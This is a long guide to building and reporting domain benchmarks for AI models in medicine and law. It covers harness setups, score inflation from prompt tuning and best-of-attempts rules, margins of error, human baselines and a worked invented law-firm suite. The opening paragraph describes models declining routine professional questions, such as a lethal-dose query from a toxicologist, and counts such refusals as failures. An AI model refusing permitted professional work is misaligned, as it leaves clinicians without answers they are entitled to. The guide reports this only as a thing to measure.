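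A model may decline a question about the lethal dose of a drug, which is routine for a toxicologist, if the prompt doesn't say who is asking. The builder can add that the user is a clinician, but only if the real product would also give the model this information. If the model still declines, the refusal should count toward the score because staff would run into it too. The builder should also count refusals separately, since a hospital can plan around a model that declines 5% of questions more easily than one that gets 5% wrong.

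### One setup for all, or the best for each?

The gap between setups persists with newer models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these scores on ARC-AGI-3:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points. Comparing Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% would reverse that order, because the two scores come from different setups.

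ARC Prize argues for a uniform setup, in which every model gets the same minimal interface, so that differences in score come from the models. The model also has to decide for itself what to write in its notes, which outsiders can read, whereas they can't see the reasoning preserved in the adapted setup. ARC Prize thinks a system with general intelligence should manage in the uniform setup.

OpenAI argues that evaluators should use adapted settings because customers do. Its models were trained to keep their reasoning, and both ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, run that way. A uniform setup can also favor some models over others. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether the official test reached OpenAI's model through an older type of interface, without features that Claude's interface already had. OpenAI benefits if evaluators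 follow its advice, but ARC Prize itself measured the much higher scores on unpublished games, which shows that the effect is real.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the effect of the harness (the software around a model). With similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, so the settings alone can't explain GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. On the unpublished games, with only the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

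The uniform setup shows how models compare when the software around them is the same, which a hospital needs to know if it plans to build its own software and switch between suppliers. The adapted setup shows what a customer can expect from a company's own tools. This is more relevant to the decision most buyers face, so a domain suite should normally take its main score from each model's best setup and publish the uniform score beside it. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

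### How trying many setups inflates the score

To find each model's best setup, the tester has to try several. If the tester picks the one that scores highest on the test items, part of its lead over the others will be luck. Small changes in wording are enough to cause this. When Ye and colleagues reworded their prompt without changing the task, 6–23% of the item results flipped between right and wrong.

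Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and any two of them give different results on a share *f* of the *n* items. Treating the flips as independent, the best of the ten will beat their true common score by about

1.54 × √(*f* / 2*n*)

where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. With 200 items and *f* = 15%, the best prompt scores 3 points too high. With 1,000 items the excess is 1.3 points. If the tester tries ten prompts for one model and a single prompt for its competitor, the whole excess goes to the first model.

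Keeping the best of several attempts at each item inflates a score quickly. If a model has a 60% chance of getting each item right, the best of two independent attempts gives 1 − 0.4² = 84%, and the best of five gives 99%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a mild version of this rule in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Claude Opus 4.8 played each public game first. If it scored below 80, the stronger Claude Fable 5 played the same game, and the higher of the two scores counted.

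They state the rule openly, and their software may well be a large improvement, because it makes the model write each game's rules as a program and test them before planning. But the 99% combines the benefit of the software with that of a second attempt, and the public games were available to anyone developing such software. The rule also uses the official score to decide which attempt to keep, but a doctor choosing between two conflicting diagnoses from a model has no answer key.

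The tester can legitimately combine several attempts at a question without using the answer key. For example, the tester can run the model five times and submit the most common answer, as long as the real product will do the same and the cost includes all five runs.

### Fixing the setup without fitting it to the test

The remedy is to tune the setup on one group of items, the development items, and score it on another. A builder with 600 items could proceed as follows.

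1. **Split the items.** Choose 100 development items at random, with every type of task represented, and keep the other 500 for the test. Questions about the same patient should all go into the same group.
2. **Read failures.** Run every model on the development items and read about 30 failures from each, or all of them if there are fewer. Read the whole record of the run, because the final answer alone rarely shows what went wrong.
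3. **Sort the failures** into model errors and setup errors. The table below lists the signs of a setup error. Some failures will turn out to be the fault of the key or the grader, as most did in the physics audit, and those need different repairs.
4. **Give each model the same tuning budget**, such as eight prompt variants and one day of staff time. Invite each company to recommend settings for its own model, and test them on the development items like any other variant.
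5. **Run the test once.** Fix every setting in writing, then run all the models on the 500 test items.

| What the record shows | Likely setup error | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model picks the same letter far more often than the key does | Sample answer in the prompt | Remove the sample |
| A right answer that scored zero | Scoring code too strict | Accept equivalent forms |
| No final answer, or a sentence that breaks off | Token limit or looping | Raise the limit, or change the reasoning mode |
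| A quick guess on a problem that needs several steps | Low reasoning effort | Raise the effort to the level users will have |
| The model works out the same thing again and again | Lost reasoning or history | Keep or summarise them |
| The model says it can't look something up | Missing tool | Supply what a practitioner has |
| The model declines a routine professional question | Missing context about the user | State who is asking |

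The counts from step 3 also give an estimate of how much fixing setup errors would raise the score. Suppose a model scores 60% and 9 of the 30 failures are setup errors. Those errors affect about 0.3 × 40 = 12% of all items. The model's accuracy on the other 88% is 60 / 88 = 68%, so if the affected items are equally hard, fixing the errors should add about 8 points.

If the builder finds a setup error only after seeing the test results, they should fix it and rerun every model on every test item. Rerunning only the failed items raises the score even if the fix does nothing. For example, if a model scores 70% and would get 30% of its failed items right by luck on a second try, rerunning those items adds 9 points. In a full rerun, the model would also fail about as many items that it first got right by luck, which would offset the gain.

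Not tuning the prompt at all can also be the right choice. A small practice whose staff will type questions into a chatbot has nobody to test eight prompts, so its relevant score comes from questions worded as the staff would write them, with the product's default settings. The rerun of the *Nature Medicine* triage test was based on a similar objection, that patients don't force a chatbot to reply with a single letter.

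### Why a score needs a version and a date

A company can update a model or change its default reasoning effort without renaming the product. The old score then describes a version that customers can no longer buy. Builders should record the exact version identifier, settings and date of each run, and repeat a fixed set of items every month or so. If far more results flip between these repeats than between two runs on the same day, something has changed and the model needs a full rerun.

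Old scores also understate what the newest models can do. According to Zeng and colleagues, the best verified score on the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.8% in July. On the same standard setup, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, and the best model scored 81.2% by early December. A hospital that ruled out a task in spring because of a low score should test current models on it before relying on that decision.

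A setup can also go out of date. Discarding private reasoning does little harm to a model that hardly uses it, but it removed most of GPT-5.6 Sol's score. When a new kind of model appears, the builder should read its failures too instead of carrying over the old settings. If the setup changes as a result, the older models need a rerun so that all the scores come from the same test.

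## How many questions are needed, and what should be reported with the score?

Detecting a 2-point difference between two models that score about 90% takes about 1,200 questions if both models answer the same ones, and about 3,500 per model if they answer different ones. A published score should come with margins of error for the total and for each type of task, and enough detail about the questions, grader and test setup for readers to judge the errors that the margins don't include.

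### The margin of error of one score

If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error. In the tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal, the best score on the 1,273 questions of MedQA was 94.7%, so the standard error is √(0.947 × 0.053 / 1273) = 0.63 points and the margin is about 1.2 points either way. The best score on the 303 questions of MedBullets was 89.1%, with a margin of about 3.5 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many questions.

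The formula is unreliable near 100%. For a model that gets 100 of 100 questions right, it gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, a corrected version that works better for very high or low scores, runs from 96% to 100%.

For rubric scores with partial credit, the standard error is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √*n*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that Meta's Llama 3 report used the formula for right-or-wrong scores on partial-credit scores too, which tends to make the margins of error too wide.

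### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A gets 91% of the questions right and model B gets 89%. If they answer different questions, one may get an easier set by chance, which makes the comparison less certain. If they answer the same questions, a hard question tends to lower both scores, and the difference between the scores depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

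With one answer per question, marked right or wrong, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

where *δ* is the true difference between the models and *d* is the share of questions that only one of them gets right. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), with a 5% risk of finding one when the models are equal. For models at 91% and 89% that disagree on 6% of questions, *n* = 7.85 × 0.0596 / 0.0004 ≈ 1,200. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on 18%, and the formula gives about 3,500, the same as for two separate sets.

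| Difference to detect | Same questions, 6% disagreement | Different questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4,700 | 14,100 each |
| 2 points | 1,200 | 3,500 each |
| 3 points | 520 | 1,600 each |
| 5 points | 180 | 560 each |

In Miller's own example, detecting a 3-point difference between models whose scores vary more from question to question takes 969 questions. Miller suggests at least 1,000 for a new test.

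McNemar's test is the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results. It checks whether the questions that only one model got right split more unevenly between the two models than coin tosses would. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,200 questions, and A alone is right on 48 and B alone on 24. A split that uneven is very unlikely by chance. Comparing only the two totals would miss this, because a 2-point gap is within the margin of error for models tested on separate sets of 1,200 questions.

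Counting which model wins more benchmarks is a poor substitute for this test. In an invented example of Miller's, one model leads by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics problems but trails by 3.1 on 164 coding problems and by 2.7 on 2,500 multilingual ones. It loses two of the three benchmarks, but only its lead in mathematics is larger than chance would explain. The interval for the coding result runs from 7.2 points behind to 1.0 ahead, so that test was too small to show which model is better, if either.

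### Several questions about one patient

The formulas so far assume that every question is independent. But many medical questions share a patient case, and a model that misreads the case may get all the questions about it wrong. These groups of questions, called clusters, make the real margin wider than the one the formulas give. Miller calculated the margin with and without clustering, using real results from Anthropic's models.

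| Test | Questions | Clusters | Real standard error ÷ simple formula | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

When planning a suite, a builder can estimate the effect in advance. With *m* questions per case and a correlation *ρ* between scores on the same case, the margin grows by a factor of

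√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose 600 questions come from 150 patients, with four questions per patient and a correlation of 0.3 between results for the same patient. At a score of 90%, the margin of error is 3.3 points instead of 2.4, as if there were only about 316 independent questions. Writing one question about each of 600 patients would give a more precise score, but a new case takes more work than another question about an existing one. Comparing two models requires the same adjustment, applied to the differences between their scores.

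### Running the model more than once

Most models give somewhat different answers each time they are asked the same question, so a single run adds noise to the score. Repeating every question reduces that noise, but running 200 questions five times is not equivalent to running 1,000 different questions.

Miller calculates the effect of repeated answers for a test on which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with one answer per question, two reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. More repeats can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the last third comes from the choice of questions.

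Whether the margin of error should include that remaining variance depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* explains that the margin should leave it out for benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test, and include it for generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. With 500 of Miller's questions and five runs each, the margin is about 1.6 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.0 for generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ reliably on a benchmark without differing reliably on the wider population. A domain suite is usually meant to support a claim about that population, so it needs the wider margin.

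NIST also recommends a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty along with each language model's ability. In tests of 22 language models, this method gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy, but it relies on more assumptions, which the builder has to check.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, makes repeated runs agree more, but Miller advises against it unless users will run the model that way. At temperature zero, a model that picks the right option 60% of the time may always pick it, and one that picks it 40% of the time may never pick it. Scores then differ more between questions, and the average score may shift.

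Repeated runs also show how dependable a model is. Suppose two agents both average 70% over five runs. One completes the same 70% of the tasks every time. The other has a 70% chance of completing each task in any run, so it completes only 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 17% of them in all five. A clinic could keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but it couldn't predict the second agent's failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), based on tests of 14 models with five runs per task, reports that consistency and other measures of reliability improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025.

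### Many comparisons

A table of ten models contains 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and the builder tested every pair at the usual 5% level, two or three pairs would appear to differ by chance. Adding separate results for five types of task raises the number of comparisons to 270 and the expected false alarms to 13 or 14.

The strictest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 45 pairs, each test would have to pass at 0.11%, and detecting the 2-point difference would take about 2,500 shared questions instead of 1,200. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.11%, the second with 0.22% and so on. It accepts every result up to the last one that passes, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5%.

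The builder should decide before the test which comparisons matter most. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how web search and other conditions change models' answers, applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons to its main tests and labels the rest exploratory. A hospital choosing between two models has one main comparison, so it doesn't need a correction.

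### Intervals for each type of task

A weighted average can stay the same even when the scores for individual tasks change. Suppose a clinic's work is 20% factual questions, 30% referral letters and 50% treatment plans. If a new model is 10 points better at letters, 6 points worse at treatment plans and no different on factual questions, the weighted total doesn't change (0.3 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 0), but the clinic would care a great deal about the difference.

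Each type therefore needs its own score and margin. The margin of the weighted total is

1.96 × √(Σ *w<sub>k</sub>*² *p<sub>k</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>k</sub>*) / *n<sub>k</sub>*)

where *w<sub>k</sub>* is the type's share of real work, *p<sub>k</sub>* the score on it and *n<sub>k</sub>* its number of items. With 100 items of each type, the results for the clinic's first model would look like this.

| Type of task | Score | Margin of error |
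|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 90% | 5.9 points |
| Referral letters | 70% | 9.0 points |
| Treatment plans | 50% | 9.8 points |
| Weighted total | 64% | 5.7 points |

If the builder moved items from factual questions to treatment plans, where the model is least predictable and the weight is largest, the total score from the same 300 items would have a margin of 5.1 points. The gain is small, and the margin for factual questions alone would rise to about 9 points. An even split is reasonable when readers will use the separate scores.

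### When most models get most questions right

All twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison correctly answered the same 1,448 of the 3,076 medical questions (47%), and all twelve missed another 107 (3.5%). Only the remaining half could affect the ranking, and the four leading models disagreed on only 445 questions.

Those four had overlapping intervals on every benchmark. Overlap alone doesn't prove a tie, because a paired test can still find a reliable difference. On MedQA, though, their scores ranged from 94.0% to 94.7%, a difference of nine questions. If the highest and lowest scorers disagree on 6% of the questions, the margin of error on their difference is 1.3 points, which is larger than the 0.7-point gap between them.

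Dropping the questions that every model solves widens the gaps between scores without making them any more certain. In *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on restricted exam questions from 2019 to 2024. On the 3,227 text questions of the first exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.6% and GLM-5 scored 99.1%. On the 93 questions that at least two leading models had missed, they scored 89.2% and 75.3%. The gap grew from half a point to 14 points, but it amounts to 17 questions in the full set and 13 in the small one. Questions in the small set are also more likely to have wrong answer keys, because they were selected from the models' mistakes.

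Fewer new questions are needed if they separate the models better than the old ones do. If the models disagree on 18% of the new questions and differ by 6 points on them, about 385 new questions give the same power as 1,200 old ones.

Choosing questions that people find hard may not produce this effect. Cirkel and colleagues found only a modest correlation, 0.32 to 0.33, between how difficult a question was for students and for models. On the 128 first-exam questions that at most 30% of students answered correctly, four leading models still scored 97% to 99%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, NIST found a similarly weak link between the difficulty that question writers assigned and the difficulty for 22 models. Physicians' ratings remain useful for describing a suite, but the builder should try new questions on several companies' models before paying for hundreds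 of them.

### Who is the human in "above human level"?

Nananukul and Kejriwal compare their models with expert scores from earlier work. The best model was 7.7 points above the expert score on MedQA and 3.6 points above it on PubMedQA, but 6.2 points below it on MedMCQA. The expert scores come without margins of error. If the 78% expert score on PubMedQA rests on one answer to each of the 500 questions, its margin is about 3.6 points, and the best model's lead could be due to chance.

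The German study has a much firmer baseline, because it uses the results of 119,878 real exam sittings. On the text questions, students averaged 71.2% in the first exam, taken after the second year, and 74.7% in the second exam, taken after the fifth. Even the small open model gpt-oss 20B scored 94.2% and 89.6%. This supports the claim that these models do better than the average medical student on written questions, but not that they do better than practising doctors, who didn't take the test.

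An average score can also hide a type of question on which people do better than the model. Mistral Large 3 scored 87.8% on the whole first exam, far above the students, but on the questions with images it scored 46.2% and the students scored 64.3%.

The conditions of the test matter as much as the people who take it.

| Condition | How it can change the human score |
|---|---|
| Who takes the test | A general practitioner answering questions from 20 specialties will score lower than 20 specialists each answering their own |
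| Time | An exam may allow a minute or two per question, while a doctor can spend an hour reading about a difficult case |
| Tools | Without a drug database or guidelines, the test partly measures memory |
| Incentive | Exam candidates need to pass, while volunteers on a flat fee may hurry |

The physicians who scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional had unlimited time and web access, so the comparison favors them in those two respects.

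Experts also vary in how well they score. Suppose doctors' true scores on a suite average 80%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A model that scores 85% is better than the average doctor, but about a quarter of doctors are better than the model. The claim should therefore include the share of doctors that the model outscored. The comparison also needs enough doctors, because with only 20, their average has a margin of error of at least 3.5 points, however many questions each one answers. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), human baselines should be statistically robust.

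### What to report

The main official guidance on reporting is new. NIST published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as preliminary, voluntary practices for developers, buyers and outside testers. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item, and describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

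The list below follows that advice and adds the checks for inflated and deflated scores. Its entries are invented examples for a suite with 600 private free-text items.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and weights | Written work in UK general practice, in English. Factual questions 20%, letters 30%, treatment plans 50%, from one month's task log. No items on scheduling |
| Item sources and dates | 600 items about 420 patients, written by 14 general practitioners between March and June 2026 |
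| Test setup | Exact model version, run dates, prompt, reasoning effort, token limit, tools, three runs per item, and how the builder chose the settings |
| Grader and its error rates | Grader's exact version. It accepted 96% of 200 right answers and rejected 94% of 200 wrong ones, as labelled by physicians |
| Audit of the answer keys | Two doctors read every failure and 80 random passes. They repaired 14 keys and removed 5 items, which raised the score by 2 points |
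| Contamination checks | The model scored 1 point higher on 300 published items than on the private ones, with a margin of 6 points either way |
| Score and intervals | Total 73% (69–77), or 74% (70–79) after correcting for grader error. Factual questions 90% (85–95), letters 80% (73–87), treatment plans 62% (56–68) |
| Human comparison | 20 general practitioners with their usual reference tools and no time limit, and the share of them that the model outscored |
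| Suite version | Version 2.1, with a list of the items that changed since 2.0 |

The interval widens after the correction because the grader's error rates are themselves estimates from 400 labelled answers. None of the intervals reflects missing task types or undetected leaks, so the other rows are still needed even if the margin is narrow.

Builders should also publish a table of which items each model got right, with an ID for each item and for the patient it concerns. Outsiders can then run paired tests and adjust for clusters of items about the same patient, which they can't do from the totals. The table doesn't reveal the questions, so builders can publish it even for a private suite. Transcripts would reveal them, so builders should withhold those until they retire the items.

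## How would you build such a suite for legal work, step by step?

Legal benchmarks have mostly measured whether a model can classify short legal texts or pass exams. Newer ones test whether it can complete a legal research task, and the same models do far worse on those. A firm that builds its own suite can use the steps from the earlier sections, but it also has to handle statutes that change, differences between states, questions with several defensible answers, invented citations and client confidentiality.

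### From short questions to legal research

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tasks, many written by lawyers, from 36 sources. It groups them by kind of reasoning, such as spotting the legal issue in a story, recalling a rule or interpreting a document. One task shows a contract clause and asks whether it gives one party the right to audit the other. In 112 of the tasks there are only two possible answers, so guessing earns about 50%. GPT-4 did best of the 20 models compared, and its averages ranged from 59.2 on recalling rules to 89.9 on deciding the outcome of a case.

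Guha and colleagues acknowledge that the texts are short, most of the law is American, every question has one objectively correct answer, and commercial models may have been trained on some of the tasks.

LegalBench no longer separates good models well. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reports in its *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (updated 1 October 2026) that the best model scored 88.56% and the 38th scored 84.07%. Vals AI also built a much harder test. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 413 research questions written by practising US lawyers. In one question, a haulage company's leased refrigerated trailers have broken down, the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, and the company wants to know whether it can stop paying the leasing firm.

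The models could search the web and a database of court opinions. An answer passed only if it met every criterion in its rubric, about nine on average, and its citations checked out. Some models with nearly equal LegalBench scores scored very differently on this test.

| Model | LegalBench | Legal Research Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5% | 40.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 85.4% | 29.8% |
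| Grok 4.3 | 84.5% | 15.3% |

The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the questions but earned 85.4% of the available rubric points. Without tools, it passed 8.7%. All 13 models came out between February and June 2026, so newer ones may do better.

A pass rate of this kind depends partly on how finely the lawyers divide an answer into criteria. The average pass rate was 41.8% on questions with six criteria or fewer and 15.2% on those with 13 or more. Questions with longer rubrics may be harder, but more criteria also give a model more chances to miss one.

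Grader errors have a similar effect. Drozdov and colleagues checked their grader, GPT-5.4, against lawyers on 341 criteria. It wrongly passed 5.6% of all the criteria and wrongly failed 7.0%. Because the lawyers had passed about two thirds of the criteria, the grader accepted about 17% of those the lawyers failed and rejected about 10% of those they passed. If it rejected 10% of met criteria independently, an answer that met all nine of its criteria would pass only 0.9<sup>9</sup> ≈ 39% of the time. The errors probably cluster in a few answers, because the grader and the lawyers agreed on whether the whole answer passed in 86.7% of cases, though this comes from only 45 answers.

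### The dispute over GPT-4's bar exam percentile

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing exam in many US states, with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, kept the reported score of 298 out of 400 and changed only the comparison group.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
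|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90th percentile | 69th |
| July test-takers in Illinois | 68th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 15th |

GPT-4 looks best against the February group because most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July. Martínez had to estimate the last two rows from averages and pass rates because the examiners don't publish percentiles, and the paper's summary puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile among people who passed, instead of the 45th. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 reject the lower estimate.

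The score itself is also uncertain. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly (75.6% against 75.7%), but the original graders had marked the essays without a formal rubric or the training that bar examiners receive. GPT-4's multiple-choice score also depended on the prompt, rising from 70.9% with a bare prompt to 79.5% with a detailed one that included worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

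A law firm should compare a model with the lawyers who would otherwise do the work, with access to their usual databases, rather than with any of these groups. The exam covers general principles, not the law of any one state, and people take it without reference books.

### Tests of contract review and drafting

*ContractEval* (2025) tests 19 models on finding commercial contract clauses that fall under 41 categories of risk. It measures whether the model finds the right clause, how closely the quoted passage matches the reference, and how often the model wrongly replies that the contract has no such clause. A model could do well on all three and still give wrong advice about whether a particular client should accept the clause.

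The Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, comes closer to testing complete jobs. According to *Parthenon Law* (2026), the benchmark has 1,251 client matters in 24 practice areas, with a median of 57 criteria per matter. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently, would meet all 57 in only about 5% of such matters. A firm would need to know which of the 57 criteria are important before it could use the result.

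Drafting is the hardest of these tasks to grade. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a Polish study of three court-style judgments that models wrote for a professional exam. A model grader with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

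Nagl also describes an experiment in which lawyers judged answers written at three levels of quality. When the lawyers compared answers in pairs, they recovered the order almost perfectly, but their rubric scores barely reflected it. Pairwise comparison is therefore a good way to choose between two models, but it doesn't show whether either model's draft is good enough to send to a client.

### An invented firm and its tasks

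The rest of this section uses an invented firm with invented numbers. The firm reviews commercial contracts and researches statutes for clients in California and Texas, and it wants to know how often a model's first draft is good enough to pass to a lawyer for a final check. The suite weights tasks by their share of the hours in two months of the firm's time records.

| Task | Share of hours | Items written | What the model does |
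|---|---|---|---|
| Contract review | 40% | 160 | Finds every clause that breaks the client's checklist |
| Clause drafting | 20% | 110 | Rewrites a clause to the client's instructions |
| Current statutes | 30% | 170 | Answers a question about the law today, with citations |
| Past or multi-state statutes | 10% | 120 | Works out which version or which state's law applies, then answers |

The last task has more items than its share would give it, because the firm expects many errors there and wants a separate score.

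In each task, 40% of the items come from public material from 2025, such as published court decisions and contracts filed by listed companies. The other 60% come from matters the firm opened after March 2026, with the facts rewritten, and the firm keeps these items private. The tested model has a training cutoff of January 2026, so it may have seen the public material but not the new matters. No two items share a contract or a client, so the simple formulas for the margin of error apply.

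### Writing questions that have an answer

The private items start from confidential files. Drozdov and colleagues avoided using confidential material by having lawyers invent every case, but the firm wants the flaws of real contracts, such as missing schedules and contradictory definitions. It keeps those flaws and changes the parties, amounts, industry and places, because a single unusual deal can identify a client even with the names removed. A lawyer who worked on the original matter then tries to recognise it in the rewritten version. The firm also asks its clients' permission and signs the same kind of contract with the model's provider as any builder of a private suite. For clients who refuse any outside provider, the firm can only test models that run on its own computers.

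Changing a date while rewriting can change the right answer. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes a German tenant who emails an objection to an eviction. Such an objection has been valid since 1 January 2025, but before that the law required a signed letter. The version of a law that applies is generally the one in force when the events happened, though there are exceptions (*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, 2026). The firm therefore puts the date of the events in every question and records the version of the statute behind every answer.

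*NitiBench+* (2026) found that only 9 of the 53 legal benchmarks it examined included a statute version. It also found that 2.3% of the citations in the same team's earlier benchmark of Thai law were out of date after two years.

Every question also names the state. California refuses to enforce most clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor, while Texas enforces many of them, so the answer to a question about such a clause depends on where the employee works. The score applies only to the two states in the suite. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of 649 Chinese legal tasks, similarly warns that its scores may not reflect how models perform in other legal systems.

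Lawyers often disagree even when the date and state are specified. Nagl cites a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each script, and the highest and lowest marks for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Model graders may score minority views unfairly. In a Thai study that Nagl describes, three examiners read an answer differently, and 22 of 26 model graders scored it in or near the majority's range. None reproduced the minority's reading, although it was defensible.

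The firm has a second lawyer answer each question before seeing the author's answer, and the rubric accepts every answer that both lawyers consider defensible. The rubric gives credit for the argument as well as the conclusion. If a model's answer takes a position the rubric doesn't list, a lawyer grades it. The firm keeps disputed questions, though dropping them would be easier, because the suite would otherwise cover only settled law, and clients often pay for advice on the unsettled parts.

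### Checking the answer keys

The firm first runs the model on all 560 items. Two lawyers who wrote none of the items then read every one with its key, including those the model passed. They find 60 faulty items (11%). The key is wrong in 22 of them, relies on an outdated statute in 14, and can't be derived from the facts given in the other 24. The firm discards all 60.

The model passed only 8 of the 60 faulty items, so discarding them raises its score on every task. The firm's discard rate is modest compared with that of Prior and colleagues, who had a model write their questions. Legal experts accepted only 312 of the 697, so a firm that generates its items this way should produce more than twice as many as it needs.

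### Grading the answers and checking citations

A model grader marks each answer as acceptable or not. Because of the Polish result, each rubric names the errors that fail an answer outright, such as applying the wrong state's law. For clause drafting, the firm can start its list from *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), which sets out 34 ways a generated clause can fail across 22 types of clause. The firm should also check the grader on each task separately. *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, chose its grader for overall agreement with experts, but another candidate was better at grading drafted documents.

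Research answers also go through a citation check. Drozdov and colleagues failed any answer with an invalid link or a link to something other than the claimed authority, which removed another 4.3% of runs that had met every criterion. This rule can deflate a score, because a link can be dead even when the case it cites is real. The firm's program looks up each cited case and statute in a legal database, and a lawyer checks those it can't find. If the program finds the source, the grader reads it to see whether it supports the claim. Of the 250 research answers left in the suite, 10 cite an authority that doesn't exist. These answers fail, and the firm also reports them separately as 4%, with an interval of 2% to 7%, because a lawyer who files an invented case with a court can face sanctions.

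Lawyers then mark a random sample of 150 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. They accept 100 and reject 50. The grader accepted 94 of the 100 right answers and rejected 43 of the 50 wrong ones (86%). With the correction for grader error from the section on free-text answers, the true score on each task is

(grader's score − 14) / 0.80

where 14 is the percentage of wrong answers that the grader accepts. The table shows how each task's score changes.

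| Task | All items, original keys | Faulty items removed | Corrected for grader error | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract review | 82.5% | 86% | 90% | 8 points |
| Clause drafting | 50% | 54% | 50% | 13 points |
| Current statutes | 70% | 78% | 80% | 9 points |
| Past or multi-state statutes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 13 points |

The grader deflated the score on contract review by 4 points and inflated the score on past or multi-state statutes by 6. On two tasks, errors from the faulty answer keys and the lenient grader cancelled out, so the original scores of 50% and 40% were correct by accident. Correcting only the keys would have made both scores less accurate.

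### Comparing items from before and after the cutoff

The 500 remaining items are 200 public ones from before the model's cutoff and 300 private ones from after it. The grader accepted 74% of the model's answers on the public items and 66% on the private ones. An older model, whose training data stops at the end of 2024 and so can't include either group, scored 52% and 48%. The private items therefore seem about 4 points harder, and the other 4 points of the gap may come from public items leaking into the newer model's training data.

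The grader's mistakes shrink real differences to 80% of their size, so those 4 points correspond to 5 points of real accuracy, assuming the grader is equally accurate on the older model's answers. Public items make up 40% of the suite, so the leak raised the total by about 0.4 × 5 = 2 points.

This estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so there may be no leak. Small batches often weaken legal results, as with the reworded law questions in an earlier section.

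### The total before and after correction

| Step | Total | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Every item counts equally, original keys | 63.2% | |
| Weight the tasks by share of hours | 68.0% | +4.8 |
| Remove the 60 faulty items | 73.2% | +5.2 |
| Correct for grader error | 74.0% | +0.8 |
| Subtract the estimated leak | 72.0% | −2.0 |

The raw score is 63%, with an interval of 59% to 67%. The corrected score is 72%, with an interval of 63% to 81%. The corrected score is the best estimate, and it falls outside the raw interval. The corrected interval is more than twice as wide because it includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates and in the size of the leak.

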